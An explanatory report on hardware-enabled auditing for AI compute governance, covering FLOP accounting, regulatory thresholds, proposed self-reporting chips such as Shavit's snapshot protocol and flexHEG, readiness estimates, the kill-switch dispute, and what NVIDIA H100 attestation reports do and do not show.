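# GPU auditing and attestation for compute governance: what hardware-enabled auditing can establish

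## GPU clusters, training runs and what an auditor needs to know

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so a government can regulate these models by tying rules to the chips. It then needs a way to check compliance. The operator, which owns or runs the chips, declares what it did with them. The auditor, who may be a regulator, a foreign inspector or a hired firm, must decide how much of the declaration to believe. Hardware-enabled auditing tries to base that decision on evidence from the machines, such as signed reports from the chips, readings of their power draw, or the results of rerunning part of the computation.

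### Chips, clusters and a single training step

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which means repeating one simple calculation for millions of pixels. Neural networks also repeat a simple calculation, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, so GPUs suit them well. The usual unit of this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, near 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.

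The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so operators put several GPUs (often eight) in each server and connect the servers with a fast network to form a cluster. Clusters vary widely in size. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs, that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384, and that Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 running in Memphis by July 2024.

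A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values in repeated steps. In each step, the GPUs take a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and run the forward pass, in which each layer of the model multiplies its input by its weights and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer produces a prediction. A formula then measures the prediction's error. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, an update rule called the optimizer moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

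The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, and a count for a single layer shows why. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, sets it out. Let the layer have n weights in a matrix W, with input x, output y and error L. The forward pass computes y = xWᵀ, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 2n FLOP per token. The backward pass has two products to compute. One is (∂L/∂y)W, the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer before it needs in order to continue. The other is (∂L/∂y)ᵀx, the gradient for the weights, which the optimizer needs. Each costs another 2n, and the sum is 6n. For a whole model with N weights and D training tokens, the compute C is therefore roughly

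C ≈ 6 × N × D

The optimizer hardly matters in this sum, because it touches each weight once per step while a batch may hold millions of tokens.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The weights stay fixed and only the forward pass runs, which takes about 2N FLOP per token, a third of what training takes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) treat this difference as a physical limit on cheating, since training always requires energy for the backward pass. But the difference is per token. A GPU that serves three times as many tokens as another GPU trains on does the same amount of arithmetic, so an auditor who sees only the total energy cannot tell the two apart and needs the pattern over time or some other signal.

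The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear. In some newer methods, a model generates many answers, a separate process scores them, and the scores guide the next weight update. Erben and colleagues note that these "self-play" methods and the production of synthetic training data both rely heavily on inference-style computation. A GPU that runs only forward passes may therefore still be part of a training run.

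### Why rules count operations

A regulator would presumably prefer to regulate what a model can do, but nobody knows that for certain before the model exists, so compute serves as a proxy. Erben and colleagues defend it because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate the figure in advance, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so the burden falls on rich developers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can restrict access to chips in a way they cannot with data or algorithms. Erben and colleagues concede that the proxy is getting worse in one respect, because developers now gain capability from methods applied after the main training phase and from extra computation when the model is used, and a count of pre-training FLOP misses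 much of that gain.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission, providers of such models must assess and mitigate systemic risks. The United States had a higher threshold for a time. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers. Its interim criteria covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large clusters also had to report them and their locations. The order counted a cluster as large if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory reach 10^20 operations per second. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148*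 (2025) revoked that order on 20 January 2025.

The figure of 10^26 is still a handy one for getting a sense of scale. The compute of a run equals the number of GPUs, times their peak speed, times the duration, times the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the GPUs achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues report utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Take 40 per cent of an H100's peak, or 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. This throughput is an assumption, and everything below scales with it. Then

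10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 GPU-seconds ≈ 69 million GPU-hours,

or some 145 days on 20,000 GPUs. At 20 per cent utilisation the same run takes 289 days and at 60 per cent 96.

Those 20,000 GPUs have a combined peak of about 2×10^19 FLOP per second, a fifth of the order's reporting threshold for clusters. So their owner could have trained a reportable model in five months on a cluster too small to report. A rule based on what a cluster can do may miss what it was used for, and vice versa.

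The operator's figure for a finished run is somewhat imprecise. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06×10^25, a gap of about 6 per cent. Estimates from hardware and estimates from model size can differ by a factor of two where some inputs are guesses. The total also depends on which operations are counted. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes Megatron-LM, training software that saves memory by discarding intermediate results and rerunning the forward pass to recover them. The hardware then does about eight operations for every six the formula counts, so a run of 8×10^25 FLOP by the formula comes to nearly 1.07×10^26 on the chips. Whether that run crossed the American threshold would have depended on a definition that the order left to the Secretary of Commerce.

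Such precision may seem pointless while nobody checks the numbers. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

### What the auditor asks, and of whom

Suppose an operator declares one training run of 8×10^25 FLOP on 20,000 GPUs, and no other large job. That short declaration bundles several claims, and an auditor may need to ask about each:

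- Which chips exist, and where are they?
- How are they configured? This covers their firmware (the built-in software that controls a device), whether their security features are on, and how fast the links between servers are.
- Are they training? They might be doing inference, or a weather simulation.
- How much compute did the run use?
- Which model did it produce, and from which data? The lower American line for biological sequences shows why the total is sometimes not enough.
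- Was anything left out? There may be undeclared jobs on the known chips, or chips in a building that the auditor has never heard of.

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a register of chips and their locations is not enough for a regulator who does not know what the chips are doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which describes a design for chips with a built-in monitor, likewise treats the quantity of computation and the data used as separate problems. A running total of operations would show how much computation was done, but showing which data was used requires a record of that data.

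Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, arrange similar questions into four tasks. The auditor must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters are missing from the declaration. Their reason for separating the tasks is that a cheat needs to get past only one of them and will pick whichever is weakest. Excellent evidence about the declared run is worth little if the operator can rent a second cluster unnoticed. (The argument leaves aside an operator who spreads small violations over several tasks, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.)

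How hard an audit is depends on who is checking whom. It is easiest when a cloud provider checks a tenant, a customer who rents its GPUs. The tenant controls its own programs, but the provider controls the operating system and the hardware, and already collects usage data for billing. A tenant can still disguise its job or split a run among several providers, each of which sees a part that looks harmless. The check is also weaker evidence when the provider and the AI developer belong to the same company.

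A company that owns its GPUs controls all the software and could alter readings before anyone else sees them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore have to assume hardware that prevents the company from disabling or faking the readings. A regulator does have legal powers to demand documents, and it can compare the company's two compute estimates with its energy use. Erben and colleagues consider this comparison highly feasible under the AI Act, but they acknowledge that it would not expose fraudulent reporting, since a company that lies carefully can make the numbers agree. The regulator's legal powers also don't extend beyond its borders, and around three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

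Between states, such powers may not exist beyond what a treaty grants, and the operator may have help from a government's intelligence services. The inspected state also worries that inspectors will steal its models. Trust in the chips is another problem, because a report signed with an American manufacturer's key may satisfy an American regulator, but a rival state would have to trust the manufacturer first. Ansari argues that the realistic standard for governance hardware is tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, and that nobody should expect the hardware to keep a state from breaking in.

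### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that anyone can compute from the file's contents using a public procedure. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. An operator can therefore give an auditor the hash of a saved model while keeping the model secret. If the operator later produces the model, the auditor can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same file. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing the further training of existing models, the checker compares the stored weights with a recorded hash before repeating a training step, and rejects the step if they don't match. A matching hash doesn't show that the file came from the training run the operator describes, so the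 auditor has to establish that by other means.

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key confirm that the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly this text. For example, the US Government Publishing Office signed the official file of the order that revoked the 10^26 rule, to attest that nobody has altered the document since its release. That signature doesn't show that the statements in the order are correct. Similarly, a signature on a power log identifies the device that signed the numbers, but doesn't show whether the sensor was accurate or on the right cable.

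*RFC 9334*, an internet standards document published by the RFC Editor in January 2023, describes the general scheme for attestation with the example of a bank that refuses to deal with a machine unless it knows the machine is in a good state. The machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and the bank uses the verdict to make its decision. For a GPU, the evidence consists largely of hashes of its firmware, known as measurements, signed with a key inside the chip. The verifier compares the measurements with published reference values. If they match, the auditor has reason to think that a genuine device is running known firmware.

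That inference depends on the root of trust, the part of the chip that every later check relies on. An attacker who extracts the signing key can sign anything. Even if the key is safe, the match shows only the state of the device, and the firmware can be intact during a forbidden training run. To learn about the job, the auditor needs the attested software to record it too.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

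A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the operator had to declare. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that checking correctness does not establish completeness. Until 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme centred on the same site where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely checked declared nuclear material (IAEA, 2007). Those checks worked well, but the inspectors lacked the equipment, information and access to find what Iraq had not declared. In February 1992 the agency's board affirmed that its agreements with states also covered completeness, and over the following years inspectors gained powers such as environmental sampling and short-notice access to every building on a site.

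Hashes, signatures and attestation mainly help an auditor check correctness, because they only cover what the operator presents. An operator could provide valid signatures from a thousand GPUs and still have another thousand next door that it hasn't disclosed. To check completeness, the auditor needs to know the total available compute and subtract the uses the operator has accounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such "compute accounting", in which the data centre's operator shows that a large enough share of the available chip-hours went to something other than a large training run.

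The 20,000 GPUs of the earlier example supply about 175 million GPU-hours in a year. A declared run of 10^26 FLOP uses 69 million GPU-hours at the assumed throughput, and the remaining 106 million would be enough for about one and a half more such runs. The auditor has to assign most of that remainder to inference, small jobs, repairs or idle time. If 10 per cent of the year's total stays unexplained, that is 17.5 million GPU-hours, or about 2.5×10^25 FLOP, which is too little to hide a second run of 10^26 FLOP but two and a half times the EU's threshold. This calculation also covers only the GPUs on the auditor's list.

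## Design studies: chips that record and report their own use

Accounting for millions of GPU-hours would be easier if the GPUs kept records of their own work that the operator could not alter. Researchers have published several designs for such chips since 2023, but so far they have supported them only with argument, arithmetic and estimates of engineering effort. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had manufactured the two leading designs for metering computation on the chip or tested them against physical attack.

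### Snapshots, inspections and transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government could check that nobody had used a large stock of chips for a forbidden training run. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 5.8×10^23 FLOP. The protocol assumes an operator who is willing to break the rule, but only if it can still appear to comply.

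During training, each GPU's memory holds a slice of the model's weights, and the slice changes at every step. In one design, the firmware briefly halts the GPU at random moments, copies the slice to storage that the operator controls, and computes a hash of it. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the auditor trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before a snapshot. The chip must also reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, so that the operator can't install a version that skips the snapshots. NVIDIA has used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

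The auditor then draws serial numbers at random from a list of the operator's chips. An inspector visits those chips, or the operator ships the servers, with their storage removed, to a neutral site. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number, which shows that the operator hasn't sold it, then reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit includes these inspections because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, but may leave damage that an inspector can find.

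The operator then has to explain each hash with a training transcript. The transcript contains the settings of the run (including the seed for its random numbers), the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. At first the auditor receives only hashes of these files. The files go onto a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. There the two sides rerun selected stretches of training, starting from one saved copy of the weights and checking that the result is close to the next saved copy. If the transcript passes these checks and leads to the slice that the chip recorded, the auditor can work out the total compute, search the data for forbidden material, or test the finished model. An operator who refuses to supply a transcript gives the auditor reason to suspect a violation.

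### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a fraction f of the chips on the list took part in a forbidden run, and that the auditor inspects k chips at random. Each pick misses the run with probability 1−f, so all of them miss it with probability (1−f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 10% and k = 45, the chance of detecting misuse is 1 − 0.9^45, or about 99 per cent. This doesn't depend on the total number of chips, so if a tenth are misused, 45 inspections are enough whether the operator has 10,000 chips or 100,000. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so the auditor needs more inspections to detect it. A 99 per cent chance requires about 460 inspections when f = 1% and about 4,600 when f = 0.1%.

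Shavit's formula is slightly stricter because it counts a misused chip as evidence only if the chip took a snapshot during the run. If a chip takes λ snapshots a day on average, the chance that it has taken at least one after t days is 1 − e^(−λt). With an average of one snapshot every ten days, that chance is 95 per cent after 30 days. Multiplying f by 0.95 lowers the result for 45 inspections only from 99.1 to 98.9 per cent. More importantly, a snapshot from before the run crossed the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, and an auditor who wants to catch smaller ones has to set the detection threshold lower.

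An operator could reduce f by using fewer chips for longer, but Shavit calculates that this improves the chance of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent. A run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 145 days on 20,000 GPUs would take a year on about 7,900. Because the auditor returns every month, the longer run would have to survive more inspections.

The number of inspections looks manageable for very large runs. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP, an auditor would need 60 inspections a year at an operator with 100,000 H100s, and about 6,000 if the run could be anywhere among ten million. Smaller runs would take many more inspections to find, some 232,000 a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips three times as fast as the H100. Nobody has timed such an inspection, but Shavit guesses that one inspector could handle 1,000 chips a year, which implies 232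 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

### What breaks the protocol

The formula covers only the chips on the list, so f is zero if the operator trains on undeclared ones. To address this, Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors could count their output, trace each chip to its buyer and keep an international directory of owners. The directory would still miss the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, many of which lack the necessary security features and may be impossible to locate.

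The guarantee would also exclude some listed chips. GPUs run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way to determine whether a chip is training a neural network and should be taking snapshots, so some chips would need an exemption. Several operators could also pool a few chips each, which makes f small for each operator. An auditor can respond by treating all operators as one, but this would require many more inspections.

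The transcript is the least technically developed part. An operator could try to forge one showing that innocent data produced the recorded weights. A state might be willing to use twice the compute of the original run on a forgery, so a secure check would have to make forgery require far more compute than that while still accepting honest transcripts. Shavit defines this requirement precisely but leaves open how to meet it, noting that other researchers had already fooled an earlier method for checking training records.

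One partial defence is to require the operator to hash its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chip will record. Another is to require every run to start from random weights generated by a published procedure, so that the operator can't report one long run as a series of short ones. But the operator can't easily hash data that don't exist yet, such as the answers a model generates and learns from in newer training methods.

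### Security modules, meters and licences

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes moving more of the checking onto the chip. Every high-performance data-centre chip would have a hardened security module that stops it from running unless its firmware and software are genuine and up to date. Where the rules required it, the chip would also need an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the software were trustworthy, the operator could use attestation to prove how much computation or which dataset a run used, without revealing the data. An auditor would then have direct evidence about the run and would not have to reconstruct it from snapshots.

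Many of the components needed for such chips already exist. iPhones block unauthorised apps, and Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. But manufacturers don't typically design these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close that gap, and recommended a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in existing AI chips. Tamper-evident hardware combined with occasional inspections would be a realistic intermediate step.

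*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers to examine four options and the likely attacks on each. One option is a signed usage report, in which meters on the chip count clock cycles, memory transfers or arithmetic operations, and an auditor compares the totals with the declared compute. An operator could tamper with the meters or split the work among several data centres so that no single total looks large.

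That is why the auditor also needs to know which chips worked together. Chips could identify one another cryptographically before exchanging data, and an authority could cap the number of others that each chip may exchange data with. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around the cap by compromising only a few chips and using them to pass averaged gradients between two clusters that appear to be separate.

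Location checks time a chip's signed reply to a challenge from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator assume the worst. If the regulator tightens the estimate by assuming ordinary internet speeds, an operator with a private fibre line can make the chip look closer than it is. An operator who copied the signing key to another chip would defeat the check.

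Under the remaining option, offline licensing, a chip can do a fixed amount of computation before it slows down or stops. Each licence names one chip and carries a number that must be higher than the previous licence's, so the operator can't share or reuse it. An auditor who trusted the chip's meter could conclude that the chip had done no more than the licensed amount of work, but couldn't tell what the work was for.

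*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes extending licensing to thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block checks for authorisation and can disable a piece of essential logic, so an attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. According to Ansari, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. But Ansari considers that budget tight once each block also has to withstand attackers who disturb its voltage or infer its secrets from its power draw.

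### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a chip monitor whose rules could be changed after the chip left the factory. They wanted this flexibility because a chip takes years to design and may stay in use for years more, while rules and training methods keep changing. They call the idea flexHEG and developed it in a three-part study for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

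The first part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes placing a second processor, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. It can also sign its reports and encrypt them so that only the intended recipient can read them. A tamper-protected enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. The operator could then give an auditor a signed statement of how much compute a run used, without handing over the model.

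The rules are software, and in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose that the guarantee processor accept updates to them only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved. For a treaty, these parties could be several governments. The design would be open source so that a suspicious government could search it for back doors.

The enclosure's required strength depends on whether the device must support claims about a chip's past or future behaviour. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want it to support both. Tamper evidence is enough for claims about the past, provided that the operator couldn't open a large number of enclosures unnoticed. It isn't enough for promises about the future, because the operator could make a promise and then break the enclosure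 open. To support such promises, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently as soon as someone forced it open.

Petrie and Aarne prefer a version that routes all of the AI chip's traffic through the guarantee processor, perhaps using a modified network card, so that the auditor would not need to trust the chip's inner workings. Ansari objects that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate added costs of 1 to 2 per cent in normal circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with high-level support.

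### How ready the designs are

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related mechanisms into four grades of readiness. Some appear under two grades because their easy and secure versions are at different stages. The table shows a selection of them.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records; coarse power monitoring; physical inspection |
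| Near-term | Needs engineering, but no basic research | Location checks in software; chip registries; attestation with existing commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP meters on the chip; Shavit's training transcripts; flexHEG; off-switches; attestation that can resist a state |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically; networking limits built into chips |

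Most of the designs for chips that record their own use are in the third row. Location checks are further along. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the delay-based method on H100s. This shows that the method runs on a real chip, but not that it would resist an operator's attempts to fake a location.

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter compute, but they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and something like flexHEG for agreements between states. Mechanisms like flexHEG, which a treaty needs most, are among the least mature.

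These grades are one author's reading of published work. Ansari did not survey experts or test any hardware, and acknowledges that chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress than is publicly known.

### Lead times and the chips already sold

Even with a finished design, Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to get new hardware into all the leading chips, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation is no longer useful for training the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins serious work. If one began in December 2026, the transition would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. By their estimates, the integrated version can no longer meet that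 date.

Ansari adds four years of deployment to the CNAS estimate, for a total of six to eight years or more. The leverage to require such features depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and in Ansari's scenarios that leverage fades between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but if the leverage fades as early as 2032, the hardware might arrive too late to be made compulsory.

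The designers' main answer is to modify existing chips. A new component could plug into a server or replace its network card. Petrie and Aarne concede that an attacker might find it easier to separate such an addition from the chip, or to feed it false data. New firmware would be even faster to deploy, but it can only be as secure as the hardware it runs on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise says that retrofits might give existing hardware some of flexHEG's functions, but that many older chips would run for years with limited guarantees or none. Shavit hopes that old chips will gradually matter less as new ones get faster. That seems reasonable for the largest runs, but old chips remain a problem for a rule with a fixed threshold, because enough of them together can still cross it.

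### Trust in the chip maker

With all these designs, the auditor has to trust a company that may be on the operator's side. Shavit worries that a manufacturer and an operator could agree on firmware with a hidden way to turn off the logging, and recommends open-source roots of trust. Google has produced one, OpenTitan, and several large chip designers have agreed to adopt another, Caliptra. In the FlexHEG design, the guarantee processor would also be open to inspection.

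An open design lets outsiders check the plans, but the auditor must still establish that the factory followed them. O'Gara and colleagues note that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for an attacker to find a particular security feature and for a defender to find a hidden alteration. Ansari considers alterations made during design or manufacturing the more serious threat from a state, because one change could affect an entire production run, whereas opening up and editing thousands of individual chips is implausibly expensive.

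### Kill switches and back doors

The most public dispute is about chips that someone other than the user can turn off. In August 2025, NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects built-in controls that could disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) relays the argument that users can switch off optional software and engineers can patch its flaws, while a flaw in a hard-wired control remains.

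NVIDIA cites as a historical example the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government access to voice messages. Privacy concerns and weaknesses in the technology kept it from being widely adopted. O'Gara and colleagues also cite it, as a warning to their own field.

NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to speak up. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, China's internet regulator had demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that the chip had one.

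CNAS had anticipated the objection. It argues that verification needs no secret monitoring, because the operator knowingly makes a claim and the chip supports it, and that operating licences resemble the product keys of ordinary software. This addresses the concern about secrecy, but whoever issues the licences can still stop the chips by withholding them. The FlexHEG proposal would divide that power among several governments. Ansari finds no detailed design for doing so, and expects many states to reject any system that lets the United States turn off their computers.

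A chip that only keeps records is less exposed to this criticism, although some recording designs can also allow control. In the version of Shavit's protocol that sends hashes to a central server, the chip waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work, so the server's owner could halt it. The optional software NVIDIA prefers has the opposite problem for an auditor, because it leaves control with the operator. If the operator can switch the software off, it produces evidence only when the operator wants it to, unless the rules treat a missing report as a violation.

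American lawmakers have pursued a narrower goal. Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require exported AI chips to support location checks. In reply to NVIDIA, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the text rules out kill switches, back doors and spyware. The March 2026 committee version counts periodic on-site audits as one acceptable method. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an operator who expects an inspection can move the evidence. The same worry applies to any sampling scheme that gives the operator time to prepare.

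The industry's position on feasibility is less clear than its public statements suggest. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

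Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that by the end of November NVIDIA was requiring GPU rental companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. NVIDIA has confirmed that the software can indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

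## Examining products on sale: what a GPU attestation report says

Some chips already on sale can sign a report about themselves, though chips that record their own use are still only a proposal. NVIDIA introduced signed reports with its Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs, which includes the H100, and has kept them in the two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin. The feature is part of confidential computing, which NVIDIA sells to customers who want to run secret data or models on machines that somebody else owns. Before sending anything secret, the customer requests a report from the GPU and checks that the protections are in place.

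An auditor would use the same report to find out what job is being run by someone they distrust, whereas the customer already knows the job and distrusts the machine's owner. NVIDIA didn't design the report for auditing, so an auditor can use it to answer only some of their questions.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

NVIDIA publishes little about the inner workings. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the process for the H100 from patents, talks, the open part of NVIDIA's driver and their own experiments. It runs as follows:

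1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into the chip, a different one for each GPU. It also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device.
2. When the GPU starts, code that nobody can alter checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. Each stage then checks the next.
3. The chip measures security settings that the factory fixed, and derives a second key, the attestation key, from the measurements. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
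4. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records and the versions of its firmware and driver. Each record holds the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The attestation key signs the whole report.
6. The auditor follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.
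7. The auditor downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.

The nonce prevents an operator from saving a good report and presenting it again after changing the firmware. Without the reference values, the auditor would know only that NVIDIA had signed the firmware at some point. Gu and colleagues point out that signed firmware can still contain a security flaw or be a version NVIDIA has since withdrawn.

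The revocation check matters because the certificates may, in practice, never expire. In a sample result from Intel's documentation (2026), the GPU's certificate expires on 31 December 9999. If someone extracts the key from such a chip, the auditor will keep accepting signatures made with it until NVIDIA learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

NVIDIA is involved in nearly every step of attestation. It installs the key, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. It also runs a service that checks reports for customers. Intel offers a way to check reports without that service, but the reference values and revocation data still come from NVIDIA. "Known firmware" therefore means firmware on NVIDIA's list. Most of it is closed source, so an outsider who finds a matching hash cannot easily examine what the firmware does.

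### What the report contains and leaves out

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields for each GPU in version 3.0 of the format that the checking service returns. Most of them record whether a check on a certificate or a reference file succeeded. These are the most informative ones for an auditor:

| Field | What an auditor can conclude if it is in order |
|---|---|
| Report signature and certificate status | A key that NVIDIA certified for one of its GPUs signed the report |
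| Nonce match | The GPU produced the report after the auditor's request |
| Hardware model and device identifier | Which model answered, and whether two reports came from the same chip |
| Firmware version and measurement result | The measured firmware and settings match NVIDIA's reference values |
| Secure boot and debug status | The GPU started with signature checks on, and its debugging facilities are off |

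An auditor would also want to know whether confidential mode is on, but the evidence for this is less direct because the list has no field of that name. Gu and colleagues describe the signed report as covering the GPU's current security settings, so a GPU with the wrong settings should fail the comparison. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), CENSUS's evaluation of H100s on Google Cloud, describes a separate check, in which a program on the machine confirmed that confidential computing was on, that the GPU was not in development mode, and that it was "ready". The GPU must enter the ready state before it accepts jobs, and the report doesn't show whether it has. An auditor who copied this procedure would have to trust that program as well.

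The list has no fields describing the job, such as the program, its start time or duration, the GPU's utilisation, the number of operations or the data. It also has no field for location. The only information about other devices is an optional list of the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs inside a server.

Confidential mode may remove evidence that an auditor would want. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains that this mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. It also limits remote management tools to basic information about the card's health. The counters that Ansari would adapt to measure compute are therefore probably unavailable in the mode that gives the strongest attestation. A development mode keeps the encryption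 and turns the counters back on, but the signed report has no field for their values, so an auditor could get them only through software on the machine.

### Why the CPU must report as well

A GPU runs what the rest of the server sends it. The operating system, the training program and the driver (the software that controls the GPU) run on the server's main processor, the CPU. Certain Intel and AMD CPUs can protect this software in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts to keep the host from reading it. The driver inside the virtual machine agrees on secret keys with the GPU, and the two use them to encrypt the data that passes between the CPU and the GPU. Intel therefore describes attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete.

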